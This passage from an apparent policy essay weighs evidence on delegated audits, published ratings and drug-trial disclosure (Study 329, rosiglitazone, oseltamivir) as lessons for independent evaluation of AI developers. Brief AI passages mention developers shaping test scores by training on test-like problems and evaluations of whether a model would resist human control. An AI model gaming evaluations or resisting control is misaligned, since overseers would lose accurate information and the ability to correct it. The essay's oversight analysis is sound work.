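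The experiment did not make the audit reports more public, so it is good evidence that a delegated expert audit can change conduct without publication. But these audits had unusual support, since someone checked the auditors and the regulator could shut a plant down.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although they did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because an auditor nobody checks can just keep the money. They also warn that the colleges might collude with the auditors over a longer period.

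Credit ratings offer some further evidence on the effect of who pays the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably stood to lose more business.

The Gujarat results support the call by Brundage and colleagues to stop AI auditors depending on the companies they audit. They also suggest that refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because a developer that chooses its evaluator can still choose a lenient one.

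### Official auditors and public scrutiny

Publication relies on outsiders to do some of the checking. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared checks by official auditors with checks by villagers in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. He told a random group of villages that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Separately, he distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had to explain their spending. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the replies.

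To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug core samples from the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

The threat of a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% in villages without it. One version of the analysis gave a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40% and made villagers more likely to discuss corruption. But the two forms of public participation reduced missing spending by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

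Villagers seem to have lacked a reason to act more than they lacked information. The invitations substantially reduced theft from the wage bill, probably because workers came to the meetings and demanded money they were owed. The invitations did not reduce theft of materials, even though villagers appeared to know more about the missing materials than about the wages. A better road benefits everyone, so each villager could leave it to others to complain.

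Publishing safety evidence could run into the same problem if nobody has the time or incentive to study it. However, the rival developers and outside scientists Cotra has in mind have the skill to read it closely and more to gain from doing so.

The official auditors in Olken's study read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so the study did not compare secret audits with open ones. Their reports mostly listed missing paperwork, and village officials were rarely prosecuted, so public embarrassment and elections may have been more serious threats than prosecution. In earlier work on the same data, Olken found that audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years.

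Officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the person running the project became 14 percentage points more likely to work on it for pay. Olken suspects nepotism, but he notes that officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. AI developers could respond similarly to a narrow audit, by improving the behaviour it covers and neglecting the rest.

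A Brazilian anti-corruption programme comes closer to testing publication. Since 2003 the federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days. It sends their report to prosecutors and the local legislature, puts a summary online and informs the media. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could seek re-election in 2004. The government audited some before the election and others afterwards, so only voters in the first group could have known the findings when they voted.

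On average, publishing an audit report did not significantly change a mayor's chance of re-election. But when auditors found two violations associated with corruption, releasing the report before the election reduced that chance by 7 percentage points, or 17%. With three violations, the reduction was almost 14 points. Local radio strengthened voters' response to both good and bad reports. In places with one station, a report of two violations reduced the chance of re-election by 11 points, while in places with local radio, a report that found no corruption raised it by 17 points. Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters already expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected.

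The lottery determined when an audit happened, not how corrupt a municipality was or whether it had a radio station. Differences between more and less corrupt municipalities, or between those with and without a station, could have other causes, though the results held up when Ferraz and Finan allowed for education, political competition and similar factors. Their evidence that the reports reached voters is anecdotal. For example, one challenger showed the findings on a large screen in the town centre. Because they measured votes, their results cannot show whether later mayors stole less.

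The reports were also detailed enough for Ferraz and Finan to separate corruption from poor administration and count the cases themselves, because each report itemised the irregularities. They could not have done this from a list of which municipalities had passed or failed.

### Grades for restaurants and hospitals

A letter grade in a restaurant window is much easier to use than an audit report. Los Angeles introduced hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after that, compared with the rest of California. Their result became a standard example in research on disclosure.

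Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the original finding with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and concluded that it does not hold up. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. In an earlier version of the work, Ho and colleagues also criticised the original study for leaving out the most common food-borne pathogen after salmonella.

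In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still find a decline relative to the rest of California, but it is insignificant when they compare Los Angeles only with other parts of Southern California. The second comparison is fairer because the outbreak hit those areas too. The grades could conceivably have also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would hide a real effect, but the 20% figure is no longer safe to rely on.

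The re-analysis does not show that the grades failed, either. A few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that study designs strict enough to avoid false positives could miss a substantial effect.

There is better evidence that diners notice hygiene information when it is shown to them. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with a warning became less likely to receive another. These results are encouraging, but a grade is no more reliable than the inspection it is based on. *Fudging the Nudge*, based on more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, criticises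 both the design of grading systems and how officials run them.

Published ratings can also do harm when the people being rated can influence who or what gets counted. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed and improve their scores by turning away patients with those risks.

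*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients, and more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which was probably a benefit. But overall, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. The study covers only the first few years, so it may have missed improvements that took hospitals longer to make.

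An AI developer can shape its own scores more easily than a surgeon can, because it chooses which test results to publish and can train a model on problems like those in the tests. For a published rating to mean much, someone other than the developer should choose at least some of the tests and keep their content secret until the model has taken them.

### Publishing what bank examiners find

Bank stress tests combine expert review with publication. Examiners use confidential records to estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, then publish some of the results. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and announced that ten of them together needed about $75 billion in additional capital.

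In *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) studied how the banks' share prices moved around these announcements. Investors had mostly worked out in advance which banks were short of capital, but not by how much, and banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value. Investors therefore learned much more from the published amounts than they would have from a simple pass or fail.

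In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) also examined later rounds. They measured the size of each price movement regardless of direction, because good news about one bank can cancel out bad news about another in an average. Prices moved more and trading was heavier than usual when the results came out. Riskier banks with more debt seemed to be affected most. There was no sign that publishing the results had led outside analysts to stop doing their own research.

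These studies show that investors learned something from experts who had seen confidential files, but not that the experts were right or that the banks became safer. The 2009 results came with a government promise to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. This greatly reduced the danger of naming weak banks, which is the risk in Goldstein and Leitner's model. Nobody has made a similar promise to an AI developer whose safeguards fail a test.

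### Secret criticism with a deadline

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is an American model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. Congress created the board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It decides who may audit public companies, inspects those auditors and can fine them.

Its inspection reports have two parts. The first describes serious failures in particular audits, without naming the clients, and the board publishes it straight away. The second criticises the firm's system of quality control, such as its training or supervision of staff. By law, this part stays secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise the board publishes the criticisms.

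Under this arrangement, publication is a penalty for failing to improve, so a firm has a strong reason to cooperate, and the board can be blunt in private. But investors have to rely on an auditor for at least a year without knowing what the inspectors think of its quality control, and the delay can be much longer. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control from a report dated May 2008, the first time it had published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms.

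Research on the inspections suggests that clients care about the board's criticisms of an audit firm's quality control, which the law usually keeps private, more than about the public part of its reports. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not move away from audit firms after unfavourable public reports. Lennox and Pittman argue that people learned less about audit quality under the new system than under the older one, in which audit firms reviewed each other, partly because the board keeps its views on quality control secret. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that audit firms lost clients after criticisms of their quality control became public.

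Inspection may improve audits even if clients mostly ignore the reports. Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Governments did not decide at random whether to admit the inspectors, so other differences between countries could explain part of the gap.

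A similar deadline might work for AI if an evaluator could give a developer a fixed period to repair a weakness before the evaluator published it. Twelve months would usually be too long, since a developer may have replaced the model by then. The evaluator would also need the right to publish without the developer's consent, because otherwise the developer could miss the deadline and still block publication.

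### What the comparisons can tell us about AI

| Setting | Who chose and paid the checker | Who saw the findings | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories, new rules | Researchers, from a central fund | Plant and regulator | Closure or loss of utilities |
| Indonesian roads | Government and research funds | Officials and villagers | Repayment, shame or lost votes; rarely prosecution |
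| Brazilian municipalities | Federal government | Prosecutors, media and public | Lost votes or prosecution |
| Los Angeles restaurants | Local government | Diners, as a letter grade | Lost customers |
| Heart surgery | State governments | Public | Lost patients and reputation |
| American banks | Federal regulators | Investors, in part | Pressure to raise capital |
| American audit firms | Oversight board, funded by a levy | Public, in part | Fines, or publication of the rest |

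Only the Gujarat experiment changed who picked and paid the auditor. It provides strong evidence that this matters, at least when someone also checks the auditor's work. The table has no equally clean test of publication, because no study published a random half of identical audits, kept the rest confidential and compared the effects on conduct. Brazil's lottery comes closest, but it measured how voters responded.

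The evidence on sanctions is more consistent. Factories cut their pollution where the regulator was likely to punish them, and Indonesian audits worked best where an election was near. Confidential findings can have an effect if they reach someone with the power to act, while published ones need readers who care and can respond. A private evaluator's report on an AI company may reach no official with authority over the company and few customers willing to leave.

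The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI is measurement. In Gujarat, a college could take a second sample from the same chimney and show that the auditor's figure was wrong, and Olken could dig up the road to check it. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would resist human control, they often have no agreed measurement to settle it. An accuracy bonus could then make evaluations worse, because it would reward evaluators for giving the answer they expected their colleagues to give.

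Repeat checks would still work for what Buck calls facts. A second team could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model or compare a sample of incident records with the developer's summary. To check an auditor's analysis of those facts, an overseer would have to publish the reasoning or ask several teams to review the same evidence independently.

Another difficulty is that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models and few evaluators are qualified to examine them, whereas Duflo and colleagues had 473 plants to assign. Random assignment would also be inefficient if each new evaluator had to spend months learning how a company works. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

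Even a large trial might not show whether AI audits prevent disasters. The dispute over restaurant grades shows how hard it is to measure an effect on harm when a few large outbreaks cause most of it, and AI catastrophes would be far rarer than food poisoning. Researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as false claims in system cards or safeguards that fail when a second team tests them.

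## Published drug trials compared with the regulators' files

Drug trials allow a comparison that none of the experiments on factories, roads or restaurants made, between a confidential expert file and the public version of the same evidence. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show the regulator its failed trials as well as its successful ones, while doctors and patients have mostly relied on articles in medical journals. Researchers have obtained many of the regulators' and companies' files and checked the articles against them.

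### From protocol to journal article

A trial begins with a protocol, a plan that states who can take part, which result will count as the main outcome and how statisticians will analyse it. During the trial, doctors record each patient's progress and any ill effects on case report forms. The company translates these notes into standard codes and writes a clinical study report, the full account it submits to a regulator. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), receives the protocols in advance for every trial a company intends to use in an application, so the company cannot later hide a failure or change the main outcome. FDA statisticians also rerun analyses on the raw data, and FDA staff write a review that judges whether each trial succeeded. The journal article is a separate and much shorter document, usually written by the company and the doctors who ran the trial.

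Results can go missing at any of these steps. Staff may not copy an event from the case report form into the company's database, or may give it a code too vague to show what happened. An article can omit rarer side effects or promote a minor result above the main one, and sometimes no article appears at all. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* adds that published analyses of antidepressants mostly ignored patients who dropped out, some of whom left because the drug did not work or made them ill, although the law required companies to count those patients in the analyses they gave regulators.

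Reporting bias is the general name for this problem, in which a study's result influences whether and how people report it. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples from 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments.

### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles on the same trials. Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had put its reviews of the four newest drugs online, and the team got paper copies of the others from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

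The team searched databases and reference lists for the articles, then asked the manufacturers, sending certified letters with a deadline for reply if necessary. They matched each article to a trial by the drug, doses, number of patients, length, lead investigator and any comparison drug. Few articles identified their main outcome, so the team used the first comparison between drug and placebo (a dummy pill) that appeared in the results.

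The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, three were reported that way in journals, 22 never appeared, and 11 appeared in articles that, in the team's opinion, presented them as successes. Nine of those 11 articles left out the disappointing main result. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%, while the FDA had counted 38 in 74, or 51%.

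The drugs also looked more effective in the journals. Turner and colleagues calculated effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, that would be an advantage over placebo of 3.3 points in the journals and 2.5 in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs had larger effect sizes in the journals, by between 11% and 69%.

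The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. They also left out articles that covered several trials together, so a few of the trials they counted as unpublished may have appeared in those articles. Neither limitation does much to explain the 11 failed trials that journals published as successes.

Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when the team pooled all its trials, so a simple verdict that the drug worked was correct, and these results do not show that the FDA was wrong to approve it. But doctors also needed to know how well each drug worked so they could weigh its benefit against its side effects. The FDA had that information, and anyone persistent enough could get it, but that did little to correct the articles doctors read. Wider publication exposed misleading claims and gave doctors better information for prescribing. It also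 helped scientists, who would otherwise have overestimated the drugs' effects and recruited too few patients for later trials.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in FDA reviews | 74 | 30 |
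| Share the FDA judged positive | 51% | 50% |
| Share of other trials that journals reported faithfully | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% is 4 trials in 37. The original study had counted 3 in 36.)

Reporting had improved but was still selective. Journals published all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs but never published six of the other 15, including all five unsuccessful trials of vilazodone. Two more unsuccessful trials appeared only in a joint article, which did not handle dropouts by the planned method and so reached a positive result. The inflation of effect sizes almost vanished when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, though this also excluded many of the less successful results.

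Turner and colleagues think new rules probably played a major part in the improvement. In 2004 leading journals announced that they would accept only trials registered before they began, and a 2007 American law made registration compulsory for many trials. Lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought some of the improvement anyway. Registration lets outsiders ask what happened to a missing trial, and the public list of tests would ease Dye's problem in the same way.

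Published trials of other medicines show a similar bias, though not always as strong. *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) compared FDA files with publications for all the new types of drug approved in 2001 and 2002, and found trials with favourable results were more likely to be published. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) found less bias for schizophrenia drugs than for antidepressants.

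### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents in Study 329. Doctors at 12 North American centres randomly assigned 275 depressed patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo. A 2001 journal article by Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was safe and effective. None of the article's 22 named authors wrote the first draft, according to MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective for adolescent depression*. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a medical communications company drafted the article and that SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for uses the FDA had not approved.

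The FDA knew that the trial had not succeeded. MDedge quotes an FDA reviewer who wrote in 2002 that it "should be considered as a failed trial", because neither drug had clearly beaten placebo. An FDA review also found no evidence of benefit in another trial, with 206 young patients, where those on placebo improved slightly more than those on paroxetine. The FDA was right about the drug's benefits, but its opinion did not reach the people who needed it, and American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002.

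Regulators were less able to judge the dangers of paroxetine because they relied on its manufacturer, GSK, to report them. In 2003 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), received trial data suggesting that the drug increased suicidal behaviour in under-18s. It had not seen this evidence before. It immediately warned doctors, then investigated whether GSK had held the data back. The Independent's *Drugs giant attacked over dangers of anti-depressant drug* quotes the agency's chief executive as saying that GSK "could and should have reported this information earlier". GSK was not prosecuted. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* explains that the agency found the law at the time too unclear, and criticises the gaps in companies' duty to be candid with it. GSK (2008) maintained that it had acted properly and responsibly.

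Once regulators knew of the danger, they could gather evidence that no single company or university could have assembled without their help. In July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of other antidepressants to repeat GSK's analysis on their own trials in children. An internal FDA paper combined 22 trials of nine drugs and reported suicide-related events in 74 of 2,298 patients on antidepressants (3.2%) and 34 of 1,952 on placebo (1.7%). FDA drug-safety managers agreed that this was a concern but worried that different dropout rates might have distorted the comparison.

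For *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) went back to the original trial records. They belonged to an initiative that asks companies to correct misreported trials and encourages independent teams to do so if the companies will not. GSK denied that the 2001 article on the trial was false or misleading. The team used GSK's clinical study report and electronic patient data and, after negotiation, gained access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms.

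On the main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance and was well below the 4 points the protocol treated as meaningful. This result matched the company's own report. The 2001 article claimed success on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to the company's report, these outcomes came from a plan the company wrote about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for documents to confirm this and received none.

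The three accounts of the trial differed more on harm.

| Account of Study 329 | Adverse events with paroxetine | Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine (of 93) | The same, placebo (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 265 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 338 | 7 | 1 |
| Re-analysis, 2015 | 481 | 11 | 2 |

The company's coding system classed suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that usually means mood swings. The article left out adverse events that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and it grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common with placebo too. The re-analysis also covered the period when patients were coming off the drugs, which accounts for part of the difference.

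Even the full report to the regulator was incomplete. Le Noury and colleagues checked the original forms for 31 paroxetine patients and found 159 adverse events, while the company's list for the same patients had 136. They had chosen patients who left the trial or became suicidal, so the gap might be smaller for the rest. An expert who read only the company's report would have missed about one in seven of the events on those forms. Someone auditing an AI developer could likewise miss incidents by relying on the developer's summary.

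The re-analysis came too late to protect patients in 2002 and long after regulators had issued their warnings. It mainly corrected a misleading claim and gave scientists evidence they could use. Scientists still have to decide how far to trust such old trials. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) examined how much historical trials with serious data problems affect estimates of which drugs work best for adolescents.

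### Rosiglitazone and the register

New York's attorney general sued GSK for withholding unfavourable results from trials of paroxetine in children. Outsourcing-Pharma's *No joy for MHRA but tighter rules for pharma following Seroxat probe* (2008) reports that GSK settled in August 2004 for $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and committed itself to disclosing its clinical trial data. GSK put results in an online register. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues later used the register for *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014), which covers all of GSK's placebo-controlled paroxetine trials for those conditions, published or not. The paroxetine case also led to the discovery of a possible problem with a different GSK drug.

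In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic used the register to examine rosiglitazone, a popular GSK diabetes drug. They pooled the results of 42 trials, with 27,847 patients, in a meta-analysis. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports their main finding that patients on rosiglitazone had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. It also reports that their odds of dying from heart disease were 64% higher, but this increase could have been due to chance.

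The FDA already knew of the possible risk. GSK had given it a pooled analysis in 2006, but the agency had not yet warned the public when Nissen and Wolski's article appeared. The article gave doctors and patients information that the FDA was still considering in private, so they could choose another diabetes drug without waiting for the agency to reach a conclusion. *Rosiglitazone*, a later re-examination of the trials, reports that meta-analyses by GSK, the FDA and others supported the article's findings.

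GSK had already started a large trial called RECORD, which followed 4,447 patients and was designed to study heart disease. It found no overall increase in heart disease or deaths from it, but did find more heart failure. Its evidence on heart attacks alone was inconclusive, according to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*. When researchers added RECORD's interim results to the 42 trials, the increase in the odds of death from heart disease fell from 64% to 8%. The increase for heart attacks fell only to 35% and remained statistically significant.

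In 2010 European regulators took rosiglitazone off the market, and the FDA restricted its use after an advisory meeting. The FDA then asked for an independent check of the RECORD trial by the Duke Clinical Research Institute. According to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, the institute's experts reassessed the trial's records and confirmed the original findings. This delegated audit helped ease the alarm that publication had raised, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

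Nissen and Wolski's result was fragile because heart attacks were rare in the trials they combined. Most of those trials were short, and none was designed to measure heart disease. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that the FDA considered in 2010. In 15 of them, no patient had any of the major heart problems under study, and in another 21 the problems occurred in only one group of patients. A trial without events provides little information about relative risk, and when all the events are in one group, the estimate depends heavily on how statisticians deal with the zero. With some methods, the increase in heart attacks in Nissen and Wolski's 42 trials was no longer statistically significant. In about two-thirds of the 54 trials, control patients were more likely than rosiglitazone patients to drop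 out. If doctors stopped recording events when patients left, they would have had less time to notice heart attacks in the control groups.

Later evidence leaves the heart-attack risk uncertain and supports some of the FDA's caution, so it is hard to say that the agency erred by waiting. But in 2006 it could have told doctors that there was an unresolved signal and how weak the evidence was. A regulator does not have to be certain before it shares what it knows, and neither does an AI evaluator with an ambiguous result.

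### Oseltamivir

Governments spent large sums on stockpiles of the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they expected it to prevent serious complications. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had once supported this belief, relying on a pooled analysis of ten company trials. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that most of those trials had never been published in full. Cochrane's reviewers asked for the underlying evidence and stopped trusting journal articles about the drug. They got parts of some clinical study reports from the European regulator, but Roche did not hand over the full set until 2013.

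*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reviewed these reports together with regulators' comments. The review concluded that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions, and the trials had defined pneumonia too loosely to show whether the drug prevented it. Oseltamivir also caused nausea and vomiting.

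Regulators had already reached different conclusions about oseltamivir. The FDA's label warned that nobody had shown the drug prevented serious bacterial complications, while the European label reported fewer chest complications that needed antibiotics. Japan was more worried about side effects. *Oseltamivir Prescription and Regulatory Actions Vis-à-Vis Abnormal Behavior Risk in Japan* describes two teenagers who fell while behaving abnormally after taking the drug. In March 2007 Japan went further than any other regulator and advised against its use at ages 10 to 19, as a precaution and without good evidence that the drug was responsible.

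Other researchers disputed the Cochrane conclusions. In a 2015 *Lancet* paper, Dobson and colleagues, funded by Roche through an independent group, analysed individual patients' records. They found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about 25 hours among patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. They also reported fewer chest complications that needed antibiotics and fewer hospital admissions. But for everyone who entered the trials with flu symptoms, they estimated a reduction of about 18 hours, close to Cochrane's figure.

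The two teams agreed on much of the arithmetic but disagreed about which patients to count. Dobson's team thought a flu drug should be judged on people who had flu. The Cochrane reviewers suspected that oseltamivir itself interfered with the antibody tests that confirmed infection, which would prevent a fair comparison of the infected groups. They also pointed out that doctors often prescribe the drug without testing for flu. More data alone could not settle this dispute, but publication let readers see what it was about.

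By 2016 the argument had narrowed. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a review from that year, reports general agreement that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in healthy adults and adolescents. Randomised trials could not show whether it saved lives, but observational studies of severely ill patients consistently suggested that it did, although treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways. The review still recommends oseltamivir for hospital patients with confirmed flu and for pandemic stockpiles.

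The FDA had been largely right about the limits of the evidence, and its warning was public. Governments bought the drug anyway, and most could not have found out why the European regulator took a more favourable view. Releasing the study reports helped governments make decisions and gave scientists better evidence. It also let outsiders compare the judgment of several expert bodies, including Cochrane's earlier reviewers, who had accepted a company's analysis without checking it.

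### Errors by outsiders

People usually re-analyse a trial because they suspect something is wrong with it. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that readers might see them as biased, since doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of them together. They tried to limit bias by following the company's original protocol and coding adverse events without knowing which drug the patient had taken. Their count of suicidal behaviour still depended on judgment, and they identified three patients whom other researchers might classify differently. They did no statistical tests on the harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results.

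Restricted access made errors more likely. GSK let the team see the case report forms only through a remote system, which was so slow that effectively one person had to do most of the work. The team checked the forms of 93 of the 275 patients, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from those. Such access protects patients' privacy, but it can make an outside review less reliable than one by a regulator with proper staff and full records.

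Outsiders can also exaggerate the importance of a small departure from the planned method. Turner and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the analysis a company agrees on with the FDA is not always the best one. Its advantage is that the company chose it before seeing the results. If analysts try 20 independent comparisons on a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reader who sees only that success cannot correct for the other 19 comparisons.

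The same rule should apply to critics. Someone who tests a published AI data set for dozens of possible dangers will probably find an alarming pattern by chance, and a developer can produce a reassuring one the same way. Developers, auditors and outside critics could all record their planned analyses before they see the results. Le Noury and colleagues went further and released their own data so that anyone who disagreed with their coding could redo it.

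## Disclosure law for medicines, food chemicals and devices

Researchers could compare journal articles with regulators' files only because someone had obtained the files, sometimes after years of requests. How much outsiders can see, and how soon, depends on statutes and court rulings, which vary greatly between countries.

### Trial results in the United States

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most drug and medical device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, soon after the first patient enrols. The earliest trials of a drug, which are usually small, are exempt. Sponsors must post summary results within a year of completing a trial, though they can postpone this while they seek approval for a new product. The summaries give the main outcomes and side effects and are far shorter than a clinical study report.

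Many sponsors miss the deadline. In a 2020 *Lancet* paper, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and for 64% by the time of the study. In 2026 the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA did not say what period it had examined. Comparing the 2020 and 2026 figures therefore does not show whether reporting has improved.

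By law, a sponsor can face a public notice, loss of federal grants and a fine of up to $10,000, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The act allows a further fine of up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor does not correct the violation within 30 days of a notice, so another year without a correction could cost $3.65 million, before adjustment for inflation.

In practice the FDA hardly uses these powers. It first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice if the sponsor does nothing. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fine against any of the eight recipients. A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the agency to impose fines. Citeline's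 *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to make the pre-notices public. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

### When American agencies can refuse

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information obtained from someone else. For decades, most courts read "confidential" narrowly. Under a 1974 test, an agency usually had to show that releasing the information would probably cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied it, or would make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

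The Supreme Court ended that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country received from customers using food stamps. At trial, witnesses testified that supermarkets could use a rival's figures to choose sites for new stores. The judge found that this might do some harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the figures released. The Supreme Court reversed because the exemption does not contain the words "substantial competitive harm". It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It left open whether the promise is necessary. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

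Under a 2016 amendment to the act, agencies could withhold a record only if they could foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Second Circuit applied this rule to medicines in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Charles Seife, a science writer, had requested the file on eteplirsen, which had received accelerated approval from the FDA to treat a rare muscle disease. The agencies released more than 45,000 pages, some with redactions, according to Justia's *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022). According to the Department of Justice's *Seife v. FDA* (2020), the disputed passages described study procedures, study results, exploratory outcomes and adverse events considered unrelated to the drug.

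The court ruled that the FDA still had to show harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, though the harm need not be substantial. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022) notes that the court was the first appeals court to decide the point. The court found that the FDA had shown enough harm, and Seife lost. So even after approval, an American regulator can keep some of a drug's trial results from patients and doctors. Exemption 4 has no clause that lets a strong public need override a valid confidentiality claim.

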